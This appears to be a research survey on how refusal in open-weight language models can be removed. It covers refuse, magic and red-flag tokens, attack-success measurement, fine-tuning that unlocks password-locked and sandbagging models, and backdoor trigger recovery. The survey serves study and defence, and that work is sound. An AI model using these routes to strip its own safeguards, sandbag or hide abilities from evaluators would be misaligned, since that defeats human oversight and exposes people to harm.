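# How well refusal in open-weight language models resists tampering: control tokens, weight edits and fine-tuning compared

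## Refusal in open-weight models and what tamper resistance means

An open-weight language model, such as Alibaba's Qwen, Meta's Llama or OpenAI's gpt-oss, is one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run on their own hardware. Developers usually train these models to decline requests for help with serious harm, such as building a weapon, and researchers call this behaviour refusal. Anyone who downloads a model can change how it runs and what its parameters contain, whereas users of a hosted service can only send text to a model on the company's machines. People can weaken refusal in a downloaded model by using special tokens that act as signals to the model, by editing its internal activations or weights, or by training it further, which is called fine-tuning. Tamper resistance is how much effort, skill and data a person needs to remove a safeguard from a model they hold, and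 how much quality the model loses as a result.

### How a model comes to refuse

Weights is the everyday word for a model's parameters, the numbers (billions of them in a typical model) that training adjusts. Text enters the model as tokens: words, fragments of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. For any sequence of tokens the model computes a score, called a logit, for every token that might come next, and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities:

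p(i) = exp(z(i)/T) / Σⱼ exp(z(j)/T)

Here z(i) is the logit of token i, and T is the temperature, which the operator chooses. The software draws one token using these probabilities, adds it to the sequence and runs the model again. At a low temperature it nearly always picks the most likely token, and raising the temperature makes unlikely tokens more common. The model can therefore refuse a request on one run and answer it on the next.

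*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) gives the standard picture of how a model gets from tokens to logits. The model first converts each token into a vector, a list of numbers. Each layer then reads from a running total, called the residual stream, and adds its own result back in. At any depth, the stream is therefore the original vector plus the output of every layer so far, and whatever one layer adds stays there until a later layer removes it. A final step converts the stream into logits. The intermediate numbers are called activations. The model computes them anew for each request, while its weights stay the same.

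The first and longest stage of training, on a huge body of text, produces a base model, which only continues the text it is given. Developers then fine-tune it on conversations to make a chat model. *Chat templates*, a guide from Hugging Face, the main hosting platform for open models, explains that a conversation is still a single sequence of tokens. A chat template, a short formatting recipe that comes with the model, puts special tokens around each message to mark who is speaking. Two chat models fine-tuned from the same base model can use quite different markers, and either would perform far worse with the other's. Hugging Face calls all these markers control tokens. In the narrower sense relevant to refusal, a control token is a special token that a model has learned to treat as a signal for how to behave.

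The template is part of the software around the model, so whoever runs the model can rewrite it. They can also write the start of the model's reply and let the model continue from there. This ordinary feature is called prefilling. The guide's example uses it to get a reply in a structured data format, by starting the reply with that format's opening characters.

Refusal usually comes from two kinds of training. In supervised fine-tuning, developers collect example conversations in which a harmful request meets a polite refusal, and adjust the weights so that the tokens of that refusal become more probable after similar requests. In preference training, people or another model choose the better of two replies to the same request, and the weights are adjusted to make that reply more probable relative to the other. The better reply is a refusal if the request is harmful and a helpful answer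 if it is harmless, so the model doesn't learn to refuse everything. Both kinds of training only shift probabilities, and the shift is stored in the same weights as everything else the model has learned.

### What a hosted service has that a download lacks

A company that hosts a model does not have to rely on refusal alone. It can use separate classifiers to block dangerous requests and catch dangerous answers, and it can watch for misuse and close accounts. It can also withdraw a model, as OpenAI did in April 2025 when it reverted an update to GPT-4o after outside evaluation found excessive flattery and encouragement of self-harm.

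Few of the safeguards around a hosted model still apply once someone downloads the weights. In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, a review of sixteen unsolved problems, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) call external filters valuable to release alongside a model but trivial for its user to disable. A filter is a separate program, so someone who runs the model on their own machine can leave it off. The developer also cannot recall copies that have been downloaded. Users were downloading OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b more than three million times a month when Casper and colleagues wrote. Any protection that stays with an open-weight model must therefore be in its weights.

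### Tamper resistance is a cost

On the evidence so far, no model is tamper-proof. Casper and colleagues hold that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, so a practical defence can only make tampering more laborious. A useful measure of tamper resistance is therefore how much work it takes to remove the safeguards and what resources it requires.

Estimates of tamper resistance differ a good deal depending on who measures it. Papers that propose a defence often report that it withstands thousands or tens of thousands of training examples, whereas Casper and colleagues, in their review, put the best result confirmed by outside testers at only several hundred steps of adversarial fine-tuning. They also note that even a few thousand steps may take minutes and cost tens of dollars. Developers rarely publish any figure. Of ten widely downloaded language model families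 that the review surveyed in October 2025, only gpt-oss came with a published tampering test.

Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, turn the idea of cost into a definition. Take the released weights θ and an attack A, where the attack specifies which weights the attacker trains and by what rule. Let L be the model's error on the behaviour the attacker wants, and ε the level at which the attacker is satisfied. Resistance is then the number of updates needed to get there:

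τ(θ; A) = the smallest t for which the expected L(θₜ) ≤ ε

A model's resistance to a family of attacks is measured by the fastest attack in that family. One can also exclude attacks that reduce the model's general ability by more than a set amount.

Because the definition includes the attack, a resistance figure describes a model and an attack together, and an experiment in the same paper shows why that matters. An earlier project, Deep Ignorance, had trained one model on unfiltered data and another on data with material relevant to biological threats filtered out. Casper and colleagues cite that work as a sign that filtering can build more durable safeguards. Rosati and colleagues fine-tuned both models on test questions about hazardous biology. The unfiltered model reached 60% accuracy on its training questions after a median of 125 updates, and the filtered model after 150. The team then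 rescaled some of the weights in each model, in opposite directions, without changing either model's outputs. The order reversed, with the filtered model now needing 125 updates and the unfiltered one 225, although neither had gained or lost any knowledge.

Rosati and colleagues conclude that filtering may add little or no resistance once this effect is taken into account. Three runs per condition and a budget of 293 updates are weak support for that conclusion, and the experiment measures the recovery of knowledge, not of willingness to answer. The results are still enough to show that a step count is not a fixed property of a model.

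The definition of successful tampering should limit lost quality because a badly damaged model can score as very unsafe yet would be a poor assistant for any purpose, including a harmful one. In *TAMPERBENCH*, a test suite for open-weight models, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) define tampering as a change to a model's weights or internal representations. They count it as successful only if the model complies with more unsafe requests while its score on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, falls by no more than a tenth. When they dropped that limit and maximized the harmfulness score, full fine-tuning reduced Qwen3-8B's MMLU-Pro score from 59% to 18%.

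### Refusing, doing harm and knowing how

A model refuses when it declines a request. Whether its answer is harmful depends on whether someone could act on the content. Neither refusal nor compliance shows whether the model has the dangerous knowledge, since it can refuse with that knowledge intact or comply and make something up.

*Fool's Gold* (Russinovich, 2026) describes models that refuse as usual on release but are built so that, if someone strips the refusal out, they tend to give fluent answers with a critical element wrong. In the seven of eight models that met the study's criteria, an automated judge found fatal flaws in 51–90% of the answers to hazardous requests once refusal was gone. Counting only refusals would make such a model look completely broken, even though many of its answers are unusable. The defense is still only partial, because repeated sampling could recover some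 correct procedures.

Most studies measure the first of these, or something between the first and the second. The refusal rate is the share of harmful requests that a model declines. The attack success rate is the share that get a harmful answer, as scored by a stated judge, and subtracting the refusal rate from 100% does not give it.

### How attack success gets its number

For n harmful requests and up to K attempts at each, the usual calculation is:

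attack success rate = (1/n) × the number of requests for which the judge passes at least one of the K replies

The result depends on the judge, on K and on the choice of requests, quite apart from the model.

The crudest judge is keyword matching, which counts a reply as harmful if it contains none of a list of refusal phrases. A stricter method has another language model grade the reply against a written rubric. In the widely used StrongREJECT rubric, a refusal scores 0. Any other reply is rated from 1 to 5 for how specific (s) and how convincing (c) it is. Its score is (s + c − 2)/8, which ranges from 0 to 1, so a reply rated 3 on both scores 0.5. The rubric does not grade accuracy separately, so Russinovich's confident wrong answers could well score high.

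In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) tried several judges on attacks against three small open-weight models. One attack translated 50 harmful requests into languages with little training data. Its measured success rate was 96.0% with keyword matching, 62.7% with a trained classifier, and 2.7% with a model applying the StrongREJECT rubric. This is partly because some replies only translated the request back into English, as 31 of the 50 they read from one model did. Such replies contain no refusal phrase, but they don't answer the request either. The study is small and doesn't claim statistical significance, but the difference between 144 and 4 successes in the same 150 cases is unlikely to be noise.

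It is less clear how far to trust the better judges. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) compared six judges with human labels on 400 replies, and the best three agreed with the labels 88–92% of the time. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (Schwinn et al., 2026) found that judges did little better than chance. Both studies tested a classifier from the HarmBench benchmark, which matched human labels 88% of the time in the first study and as little as 45% of the time on one group of replies in the second.

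Much of the gap probably comes from the choice of replies. Schwinn and colleagues asked people to label only replies that another automated judge had already flagged as harmful. That removes nearly all the plain refusals, which are easy to classify, and keeps that judge's false alarms, and their data suggest that judges tend to make the same mistakes. But a lack of refusals cannot explain the whole gap, because the best judge in Mu's study still agreed with people 95% of the time on a second set with no refusals. The replies in that set all came from one fluent commercial model, however, while Schwinn and colleagues used four open-weight models, some of them under attacks that can garble the output. The harder conditions are the relevant ones for tampering research, since a model that has lost its refusals produces few of the easy cases.

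Even a decent judge can invent a difference between two models. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, work through the arithmetic. If the true success rate is α, the judge will on average report

(share of real successes it catches) × α + (share of failures it wrongly passes) × (1 − α)

Suppose two models each have a true success rate of 0.5, and the judge classifies about 80% of each model's replies correctly. If it detects 90% of the first model's successes and wrongly counts 30% of its failures as successes, the measured rate is 0.60. If those figures are 76% and 16% for the second model, the measured rate is 0.46. The second model looks safer only because the judge makes different errors on its style of reply. Tampering can change a model's style, so comparing one model before and after tampering can produce the same error.

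The measured success rate also depends on the number of attempts. If a single attempt succeeds with probability p, at least one of K independent attempts succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^K. For p = 0.01, that is 1% for one attempt and 98% for 392. Chouldechova and colleagues found this difference in attempts in an earlier paper, which reported 89% success for its own method, with 392 replies per request to choose from, and 31% for a rival method with only one.

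Simply repeating a harmful request can get past a model's refusal. Nguyen and colleagues put 50 unaltered harmful requests to a Llama 2 model a hundred times each. Every request got through at least once when responses were judged by keyword matching, and half did when they were judged by the rubric. Testing each request only once can miss this weakness, and someone running a model on their own machine can repeat a request as often as they like.

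Finally, the requests may not be harmful. Chouldechova and colleagues found a request for tips on using adult dating apps in a published set of 160 supposedly forbidden prompts. Of the ten prompts under political activities, they judged one a clear violation of the provider's policy, seven borderline and two no violation at all. Answering such requests is not a safety failure, but a model that does so will look unsafe on this set before anyone has tampered with it.

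### Levels of access

How much of this a given user can attempt depends on which parts of the model they can reach. Five levels of access cover the cases:

- **Text only:** the user sends messages and reads replies.
- **Inference control:** the user also sets the template, the tokens (including the first tokens of the reply) and the sampling, without changing the weights.
- **Activation access:** the user can read and alter the model's internal activations while it runs.
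- **Weight editing:** the user changes the stored weights directly, without any training.
- **Fine-tuning:** the user trains the model further on examples of their choice.

Anyone who downloads an open-weight model has all five. The list is not strictly cumulative, because a hosted service can offer one without the others. Hossain and colleagues note, for example, that some companies let customers fine-tune a model whose weights never leave the company's servers.

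## Control tokens that switch refusal on or off

Inference control lets a user choose every token that a model reads before it answers. In some models, developers have trained one of those tokens, called a gating token, to control whether the model refuses. A flagging token, by contrast, marks content as harmful without itself changing the answer. Anyone who runs the model can remove or replace a gating token, so tamper resistance should be measured by how much refusal remains afterward.

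Control tokens predate chat models. In 2016 Sennrich and colleagues added a marker to the input of a translation system to control how polite its translations were. In 2019 Keskar and colleagues trained a language model on texts that each carried a control code, a short label for style, content or task. The model learned the probability of a text given its code, so a user could change the style by choosing a different code. This kind of training is called conditional training, and Korbak and colleagues applied it to alignment in 2023.

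### How refusal tokens work

The person using the model supplies a control code, whereas Jain, Shrivastava and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal Tokens*, had the model produce the label itself. They wanted to adjust how often a single model refuses. Developers usually change this rate by retraining with more or fewer refusals in the data, which is expensive and must be repeated for every new setting.

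Jain and colleagues added two tokens to the model's vocabulary, one for refusing and one for responding. Their training examples paired requests with replies, and they put the refuse token before each reply that was a refusal and the respond token before every other reply. They then fine-tuned the model in the usual way. The model learns which token suits a request and what sort of reply follows each token. When it runs, it produces one of the two tokens first and then the reply.

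Because the refuse token is an ordinary token, the softmax function gives it a probability, q. The operator can sample tokens as usual, or set a threshold T and emit the refuse token whenever q > T. A lower threshold produces more refusals. In the paper's illustration, a user asks when George Orwell wrote *The Invisible Man*, which is by H. G. Wells. With the same weights, the model corrects the mistake when T is low and answers 1952 when T is high.

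A logit bias does much the same job by adding a constant β to the token's logit before the softmax. At a temperature of 1, this multiplies the odds of the token by e^β:

q′/(1 − q′) = e^β × q/(1 − q)

With β = 4, the odds rise about 55-fold, which takes a refuse token's probability from 10% to 86%. A large negative β makes the token practically impossible. Both methods change numbers the model has already computed and leave the weights unchanged, though this kind of bias has a counterpart in fine-tuning that matters when comparing levels of access.

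The model's probabilities do not reliably predict how often it refuses. Jain and colleagues found an average gap of 0.27 between the predicted and actual refusal rates, which a simple rescaling reduced to 0.23. An operator therefore has to find a good threshold by trial. This takes little compute, because seeing which token comes first requires only one pass through the model per request.

The same approach can separate different reasons for refusing. This version has five refuse tokens, one per category, and a single respond token. The software finds the most likely refuse token and emits it if the operator has selected its category and its probability exceeds T. Otherwise, the software emits the most likely of all six tokens. Alternatively, the software can add up the probabilities of all the refuse tokens and compare the sum with T.

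### Results on CoCoNot

Jain and colleagues ran their main tests on CoCoNot, a dataset of requests that a model should not simply go along with. Its five categories are humanizing requests (which treat the model as having opinions or feelings), incomplete ones (such as questions with a false premise), indeterminate ones (which have no settled answer), unsupported ones (which need abilities the model lacks) and unsafe ones. CoCoNot also has contrast examples, which resemble these requests but which the model should answer. The team fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on general conversations mixed with about 10,000 refusals and 1,000 contrast examples. They tested it on 1,000 requests it should refuse and 379 it should answer. Another model, Llama 3.1 70B, judged the replies, and its judgments matched the researchers' on about 91% of the 150 replies they checked.

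The model's F1 score combines precision P, the share of its refusals that were warranted, and recall S, the share of the requests warranting refusal that it refused.

F1 = 2PS/(P + S)

Training with the two tokens raised F1 from 0.918 to 0.940, without any threshold. Wrong refusals of contrast requests fell from 18.2% to 13.3%. Without contrast examples in the training data, the tokens still raised F1 from 0.900 to 0.914, but the model wrongly refused about a third of contrast requests whether or not it was trained with the tokens. The F1 gain also varied between models, and Mistral's score rose only from 0.936 to 0.939.

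Hardly any of this improvement concerns safety. The model refused 99.2% of the unsafe requests without the tokens and 99.5% with them. Four of the five categories are unrelated to harm, so the headline F1 mostly measures whether a model recognizes questions that it can't or shouldn't answer for other reasons.

Category tokens allow finer adjustments than a single refuse token. Lowering the threshold for humanizing and indeterminate requests raised F1 from 0.935 to 0.946 and left wrong refusals of contrast requests almost unchanged, at 11.9%. A logit bias on the same two tokens gave an F1 of 0.943. Applying the same low threshold to a model with a single refuse token raised its wrong refusals to 22.8%.

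Jain and colleagues also blocked one category token at a time. This had little effect on refusals in other categories and reduced refusals in the blocked category, except for humanizing requests, which the model kept refusing. Many humanizing requests resemble requests in another category. For instance, the model may also refuse to recommend a stock because it has no current prices, or because financial advice might be unsafe. When one refuse token is blocked, the model may use another, so blocking them one at a time understates how much refusal the tokens control together.

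### How much of the refusal depends on the token

The token and the reply usually match. When the model generated its own token, the judge counted 1,019 refusals and 29 answers after the refuse token, and 277 answers and 46 refusals after the respond token. Many of the 29 exceptions came from humanizing requests, where the reply began with a statement that the model had no opinions and then answered the question.

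The 14% refusal rate after a respond token (46 of 323 requests) doesn't show how often the model would refuse without its refuse token. The model generated the respond token mostly for requests it was already likely to answer, so these counts don't measure what happens when that token is forced onto a harmful request.

For a single request, let q be the chance of the refuse token, a the refusal rate after that token, and b the refusal rate after the respond token. The overall refusal rate is then

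R = qa + (1 − q)b

If someone suppresses the refuse token, q becomes 0 and the refusal rate falls to b. The loss is q(a − b).

Suppose a model has q = 0.97, a = 0.97 and b = 0.14. It refuses 94.5% of harmful requests, and 14% once the refuse token is gone. Another model has the same q and a, but b = 0.90. It refuses 96.8% of harmful requests with the token available and 90% without it. Ordinary testing would show two models of similar safety, although almost all of one model's refusal depends on a token that the user controls. (The numbers are invented.)

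Over a whole set of requests, the refusal rate after suppression is the plain average of b. The agreement counts give a weighted average instead:

observed b = Σᵢ(1 − qᵢ)bᵢ / Σᵢ(1 − qᵢ)

A harmful request that triggers the refuse token 99% of the time has a weight of only 0.01, while a harmless request that almost never triggers it has a weight near 1. The 14% therefore contains very little information about harmful requests, the ones that matter here.

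An appendix to the refusal token paper comes much closer to measuring b for harmful requests. Jain and colleagues tested models trained on CoCoNot on XSTest, a separate set of 200 unsafe prompts and 250 safe ones that a model should not refuse. They then turned off the refuse tokens, so the models could produce only the respond token. GPT-4 judged the replies, and the figures below count full refusals.

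| Model | Safe prompts refused | Unsafe prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| No refusal tokens | 17.2% | 89.0% |
| Single refuse token | 16.4% | 90.5% |
| Single refuse token, turned off | 5.6% | 63.5% |
| Category tokens | 12.0% | 88.5% |
| Category tokens, turned off | 6.8% | 72.5% |

On the unsafe prompts, b is thus about 0.64 for the single token and 0.73 for the category tokens. Turning the tokens off lowered refusal by 27 percentage points for the single token and 16 for the category tokens. The paper's text gives drops of only about 10 and 5 points, which match the column for safe prompts and greatly understate the effect on unsafe ones.

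If we treat the unsafe prompts as alike, the formula with R = 0.905 and b = 0.635 also implies that a is at least 0.905 and q is between 0.74 and 1. The single-token model must therefore have produced its refuse token for most of the unsafe prompts, yet about 70% of its refusals remained without it. Some of the remaining refusals probably came from other parts of training, since a model fine-tuned only on the general conversations, with no CoCoNot refusals, refused 55.2% of CoCoNot's unsafe requests.

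This result comes from one small model and 200 prompts. Jain and colleagues also suspect that the tokens work better on requests worded like the training data, in which case b could be lower there than on XSTest. Still, the result directly measures how much refusal is lost when someone switches it off with the token, and the loss is partial. Compared with the first row, the single token raised refusal on unsafe prompts by 1.5 points, but it also gave whoever runs the model a switch that changes refusal by 27 points. Ordinary opening words can have a similar effect in a model without such a token.

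Refusal tokens were not designed to withstand a hostile operator. Jain and colleagues assume that the user is not malicious, and write in their ethics statement that users of a hosted service should not have access to the respond token. A company can enforce this by filtering its customers' input, but anyone who downloads the model has access to the token because it is part of the vocabulary.

### Magic tokens and a permissive mode

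Refusal tokens label replies that a developer would want anyway. In *Efficient Switchable Safety Control in LLMs via Magic-Token-Guided Co-Training*, Si, Sun and colleagues (2025) went further by deliberately training a harmful mode into the same weights as the safe modes.

For each risky request in their training data, they had Qwen3-8B write three replies. The positive reply is lawful and constructive, the negative one is unfiltered, and the rejective one is a plain refusal. Each mode has its own magic token, a random-looking string in the system prompt, which is the block of operator instructions that the model reads before the user's message. Fine-tuning then minimizes the usual loss, with the mode as an extra condition:

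loss = −Σ log p(reply | request, mode)

The three modes let a single model replace three separate ones. The operator would use the positive mode for the public and the rejective mode when a separate filter has flagged a request. The negative mode is for the company's own red-teaming, in which staff try to provoke harmful output to find weaknesses.

An in-house classifier sorted the English version's replies to five test sets. Its labels matched the team's manual review 97.5% of the time.

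| Mode | Safe and constructive | Harmful | Refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 95.8% | 0.6% | 3.6% |
| Negative | 31.8% | 67.8% | 0.4% |
| Rejective | 11.4% | 0.0% | 88.6% |

In negative mode, 71% of replies to XSTest's unsafe prompts were harmful. The rate across all XSTest prompts understates the mode's effect because the set also includes safe prompts, which leave little room for a harmful answer.

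Refusal rates would be a poor measure of how much this model's two modes differ. The positive mode refused only 3.6% of the time, because it usually redirected the user to something constructive, and the negative mode refused 0.4% of the time. Their refusal rates differ by about three percentage points, but their rates of harmful replies differ by 67 points.

Si and colleagues also measured how well the first token's logits separate the different kinds of reply. They used the silhouette score, which runs from −1 to 1 and is high when items are close to their own group and far from the others. The model with magic tokens scored 0.131, against 0.033 for the original Qwen3-8B. A score of 0.131 still implies a great deal of overlap, although they describe the groups as well separated. The evidence that the magic tokens control behaviour comes from the replies themselves.

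Another test measured how safe the model's replies were without the right string. It used a version trained on English and Chinese together, and gave each reply 0 points if it was harmful, 1 if it was a refusal and 2 if it was safe and constructive. On the English tests, the total as a percentage of the maximum was 97.45 with the positive token, 93.97 with no system prompt and 90.83 with random strings. The original Qwen3-8B scored 78.29. The order was the same on the Chinese tests.

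A refusal earns only half marks, so these scores are not percentages of safe replies. A score of 93.97 still means that at most 6% of the replies were harmful, and 90.83 means at most 9%. The fallback is therefore safer than the model the team started from. This is good evidence about users who don't know the string and type a random one, but it doesn't apply to users who have found the real string or can change the weights.

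The scheme relies on the string staying on the operator's server, which adds it to each request out of the user's sight. Si and colleagues evidently didn't expect that protection to survive publication, since they withheld the model with the negative mode. They released a variant that keeps the other two modes and adds one for general assistance. Three automated classifiers, deciding by majority vote, rated an average of 96.7% of that variant's replies safe in positive mode and 62.4% in the new mode across six test sets. The original Qwen3-8B scored 70.8%, so even without the openly harmful mode, the released variant has a setting that is less safe than the model it was built from.

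In a follow-up, *Beyond Static Alignment*, Si, Sun and colleagues (2026) make a different criticism of magic tokens, that they fix one mode for a whole deployment. A medical chatbot, for example, should be able to discuss pharmacology and still refuse to help make weapons. Their new system, PACT, checks each request first against a global policy on the gravest risks, which is trained into the weights, and then against rules that the operator can configure. The training data include attempts to switch the global policy off, with a refusal as the correct response. The researchers call this policy non-overridable, which can only mean that text in the prompt shouldn't override it, because anyone who holds the weights can change the policy by editing or retraining the model.

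### What a secret string is worth after release

Like magic tokens, *Key-Conditioned Orthonormal Transform Gating (K-OTG)* (2025), which makes a model useful only to someone with the right key, assumes an adversary who can send any prompt but doesn't control the secret on the server. Once the weights are published, people can run the model without that server. How well the secret protects the model then depends on whether they can recover it from the weights or use the model without it.

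A string that switches a model into a harmful mode works like a backdoor, a hidden trigger that someone plants in a model during training. *Extracting and Reconstructing LLM Backdoor Triggers* (2026) finds that models tend to memorize the training examples that contain their trigger, which can expose it. In *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, Khilar (2026) identified part of the trigger from the weights alone in all 14 ordinary cases on small models, although a trainer who knew the test could hide the trigger from it with no downside. A developer therefore can't count on the string staying secret, even though attempts to recover it may fail.

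Password-locked models provide the stronger evidence, which concerns whether anyone needs the string. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, built these to study hidden abilities. They trained a model to imitate a strong model when the prompt contained a password and a much weaker one otherwise. Without the password, a model that could write good code wrote code like that of a far smaller model. The researchers then tried to restore the ability without the password.

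Fine-tuning on a few good demonstrations was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance. For tasks with long answers, such as writing code, one demonstration was usually enough, while multiple-choice questions took a few hundred. Poor demonstrations recovered less, however many there were. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for its better attempts, also recovered much of the ability when the researchers had no good demonstrations but could tell right answers from wrong. This worked only if the locked model wasn't too weak to start with.

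Giving each subject its own password added little protection, because training on demonstrations from one locked subject usually unlocked the others too. Training on demonstrations from a subject that had never been locked did little to unlock them.

Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, found the same pattern in a much larger model, Llama 3.3 70B. In this study by the UK AI Security Institute, FAR.AI and Anthropic, one team hid models' abilities behind passwords and another tried to detect this. The detecting team classified only one of five models correctly using prompts and readings of the models' activations. But training on a single correct demonstration of the hidden task fully restored performance in every locked model, while demonstrations of unlocked tasks did not.

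*A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms* (2026) and *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (2026) also recovered locked abilities, but without training. Both intervened while the model ran and left its weights unchanged. In the second paper, however, the researchers could observe the unlocked behaviour, which an outsider without the password could not.

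These results may not fully carry over to refusal, because the studies tested password locks, which hide an ability, rather than magic tokens, which hide a willingness to use one. Greenblatt and colleagues also made no special effort to harden their locks. In a toy experiment, a model locked from the start of training needed two to four times as much data to unlock as one locked later by fine-tuning, so a more thorough lock might last longer. Taylor and colleagues warn that password locks may be easier to undo than other ways of hiding an ability. Still, both kinds of model use an input string to choose between two behaviours stored in the same weights, so if training can reach the hidden behaviour in a password-locked model, it can probably do so in a model with magic tokens.

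After a model is released, keeping the string secret mainly stops people who can only prompt someone else's copy from turning off refusal. Anyone who can fine-tune the model can probably turn off refusal without the string. If the string leaks, people can use it to switch modes without updating the weights, and the developer can't change it in copies that people have already downloaded.

*Locket* (He, Duddu and Asokan, 2025) replaces the password with add-on weights that make a model refuse requests for a locked feature, so there is no credential to steal or share. This method resisted adversarial prompts better than password locking did. It protects a published model less well, because enforcing access this way requires withholding some weights.

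El Feghali, Patel and colleagues (2026) raise that last objection in *Toward Open Weight Models Without Risks*. They also consider a password in the prompt structurally weak, because an adversary can train the model to show the locked behaviour without knowing the key. Their key instead specifies how to rearrange the weights by swapping certain parts of the network, about 5% of the parameters, between layers. The model has to learn both arrangements from the beginning of its training, because swapping parts of a finished model would wreck it. It works as an ordinary model in the published arrangement and shows the restricted abilities only after the swaps.

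In the main test, a model with 180 million parameters memorized 400 invented biographies in its keyed arrangement. An attacker without the key then fine-tuned the public arrangement on half of them. Even after 100 passes through the data, the model learned only that half and recalled nothing from the other, the same result as a model that had never seen any of the biographies. An attacker with 90% of the key also recovered almost nothing.

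El Feghali and colleagues contrast this with how easily password locks are broken, but the two kinds of lock were tested on different things. A few demonstrations can bring back a general skill such as writing code, because every example exercises the same skill. One invented person's salary gives no clue to another's, so these facts would be harder to recover under almost any lock. The team also tested only two small models, offered no cryptographic proof, and found that the published weights partly reveal which units the key moves. If the design works in larger models, it would keep knowledge or skills from people without the key, but it would not stop someone from training the public arrangement to comply with harmful requests that it can already answer.

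### Tokens learned over a frozen model

Unlike the schemes described so far, *MOSAIC* (Peng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) leaves the model's weights unchanged. Each of its control tokens is a short list of learned numbers, in the same form as the vectors a model uses to represent ordinary tokens, but is not an entry in the vocabulary. The operator puts a few of these tokens before a request to make the model refuse one category of content, and can combine several sets to cover several categories.

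Training adjusts only these vectors. For requests in an active category, the objective raises the probability of a standard refusal. For all other requests, it penalizes differences between the model's output probabilities with and without the tokens, so that harmless requests still get their usual answers.

Peng and colleagues tested this on requests about addiction, alcohol, betting, horror and sex, which an operator might want to keep from children. They chose only requests that mainstream models answer by default. With five vectors per category, Llama 3.1 8B refused 99.8% of the targeted requests when one category was active and 100% when four were. It wrongly refused 4.3% and 1.8% of other requests, respectively. With written instructions in the prompt instead, it refused only 76.7% of the targeted requests for one category and 44.5% for four. Ordinary fine-tuning for one category nearly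 matched the tokens, with 99.4% of the targeted requests refused, but the model wrongly refused 7.3% of other requests. These results all come from two small Llama models.

Practically all of the added refusal depends on the tokens, and the operator decides whether to include them. In the formula, b is the original model's refusal rate, which is close to zero for these requests because of how Peng and colleagues chose them. They imagine an operator who activates the tokens according to a user's age, region or profession, and they did not test an attacker. Leaving the tokens out restores the original model exactly, with whatever refusals its developer trained into it. MOSAIC therefore offers no protection against the person running the model, but unlike magic tokens, it doesn't give that person a harmful mode to switch on.

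## Tokens that mark harmful content

A flagging token doesn't itself change the answer, so it protects people only if something acts on it, such as software that stops the reply. A company that hosts a model can run this software for every customer, but someone who has downloaded the model can leave it out, like any other external filter. Researchers have added flagging tokens to finished chat models by fine-tuning. They have also added them to the text used to pretrain base models, and this might change the model more deeply than fine-tuning does.

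### Red flag tokens

In 2025 Xhonneux and colleagues added a "red flag" token to a chat model's vocabulary and fine-tuned the model to produce it whenever a reply was harmful or about to become so. Inserting one token changes much less of what the model writes than training it to refuse, which replaces whole answers and can make the model worse at ordinary tasks.

The training loss has three parts:

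loss = a × F + b × H + c × B

F is −log p(flag) at positions inside harmful answers, so lowering it makes the flag more likely there. H measures how far the model's probabilities have moved from those of the original model in the rest of a harmful answer, after the flag. B measures the same thing on harmless conversations. The constants a, b and c set the balance. The measure in H and B is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities p and q are identical:

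D(p, q) = Σᵢ p(i) × log(p(i)/q(i))

With F alone, the model could learn to flag everything. B prevents this, because the original model never produced the flag. H stops the flag from turning into a refusal, because the model must continue after it much as it would have without it.

Training teaches the model to produce the red flag at any point in harmful text. The refuse token of Jain and colleagues comes only at the start of a reply, when the model has read only the request. A red flag can also mark a reply that begins harmlessly and turns harmful later, or one whose first words the user has prefilled.

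A provider's software can act when the flag's probability passes a threshold, even if the flag never appears in the text. The same method works for a refuse token, but the flag's probability can be checked at every step of the reply. The software might stop the reply, substitute a refusal or send the conversation to a reviewer. If the flag had a probability of 20% at each of ten positions, sampling would produce it at least once in 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89%, of replies, whereas a threshold of 10% would catch them all. But a low threshold raises more false alarms.

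The team tested versions of Llama 3.2, Mistral and Phi-3.5 on 159 harmful requests from HarmBench. The flag held up well against prefilling and automated rewording of requests. It also worked in long conversations, although the training examples had only one exchange each. Detection is easier to measure than refusal because nobody has to judge whether a reply is harmful, only check whether the model flagged it. However, the detection rate does not show how useful the missed answers would be to someone with bad intentions.

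Customers who fine-tune a hosted model through an API can erode its safeguards. Xhonneux and colleagues therefore stored the red flag training in an adapter, a small set of extra weights that the provider can add back after the customer's training. This did little damage to harmless fine-tuning. Training Llama 3.2 3B on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, raised its score from 24.1% to 61.0%. The score was 62.2% when the adapter was added afterward and 59.4% when it was applied twice. When the customer's training was an attack, the adapter improved the balance between safety and usefulness, but the provider still had to give up some of one for the other.

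The method depends on the provider keeping the weights. Xhonneux and colleagues intended it for models that people reach through a web page or an API. They set aside white-box settings, in which the user holds the weights, because a flagged answer is still usable. The H term keeps the text after the flag close to what the original model would have written. Someone running the model can ignore the flag or leave out the adapter. The method therefore leaves a downloaded model with roughly the refusal training it had before.

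In a later version of the work, the flag can also affect the answer. When the prompt includes suitable examples, the model reflects on its reply as it produces the flag, then either changes course or withdraws a false alarm. This effect lasts only while the operator keeps those examples in the prompt.

### Tags in the pretraining text

In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) extended this idea to pretraining. They argue that training a finished model to be safe only suppresses harmful behaviour it has already learned, so they changed the text the model learns from. Their SafeLM models have 1.7 billion parameters, which is small for a chat model.

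The team scored web text for harmfulness from 0 (safe) to 5. A language model then rewrote text scoring 1 to 3 so that it explained the risks or the historical context. Text scoring 4 or 5 became conversations in which someone politely declines a harmful request and explains why. The team also turned these conversations into moral lessons in the style of educational web pages.

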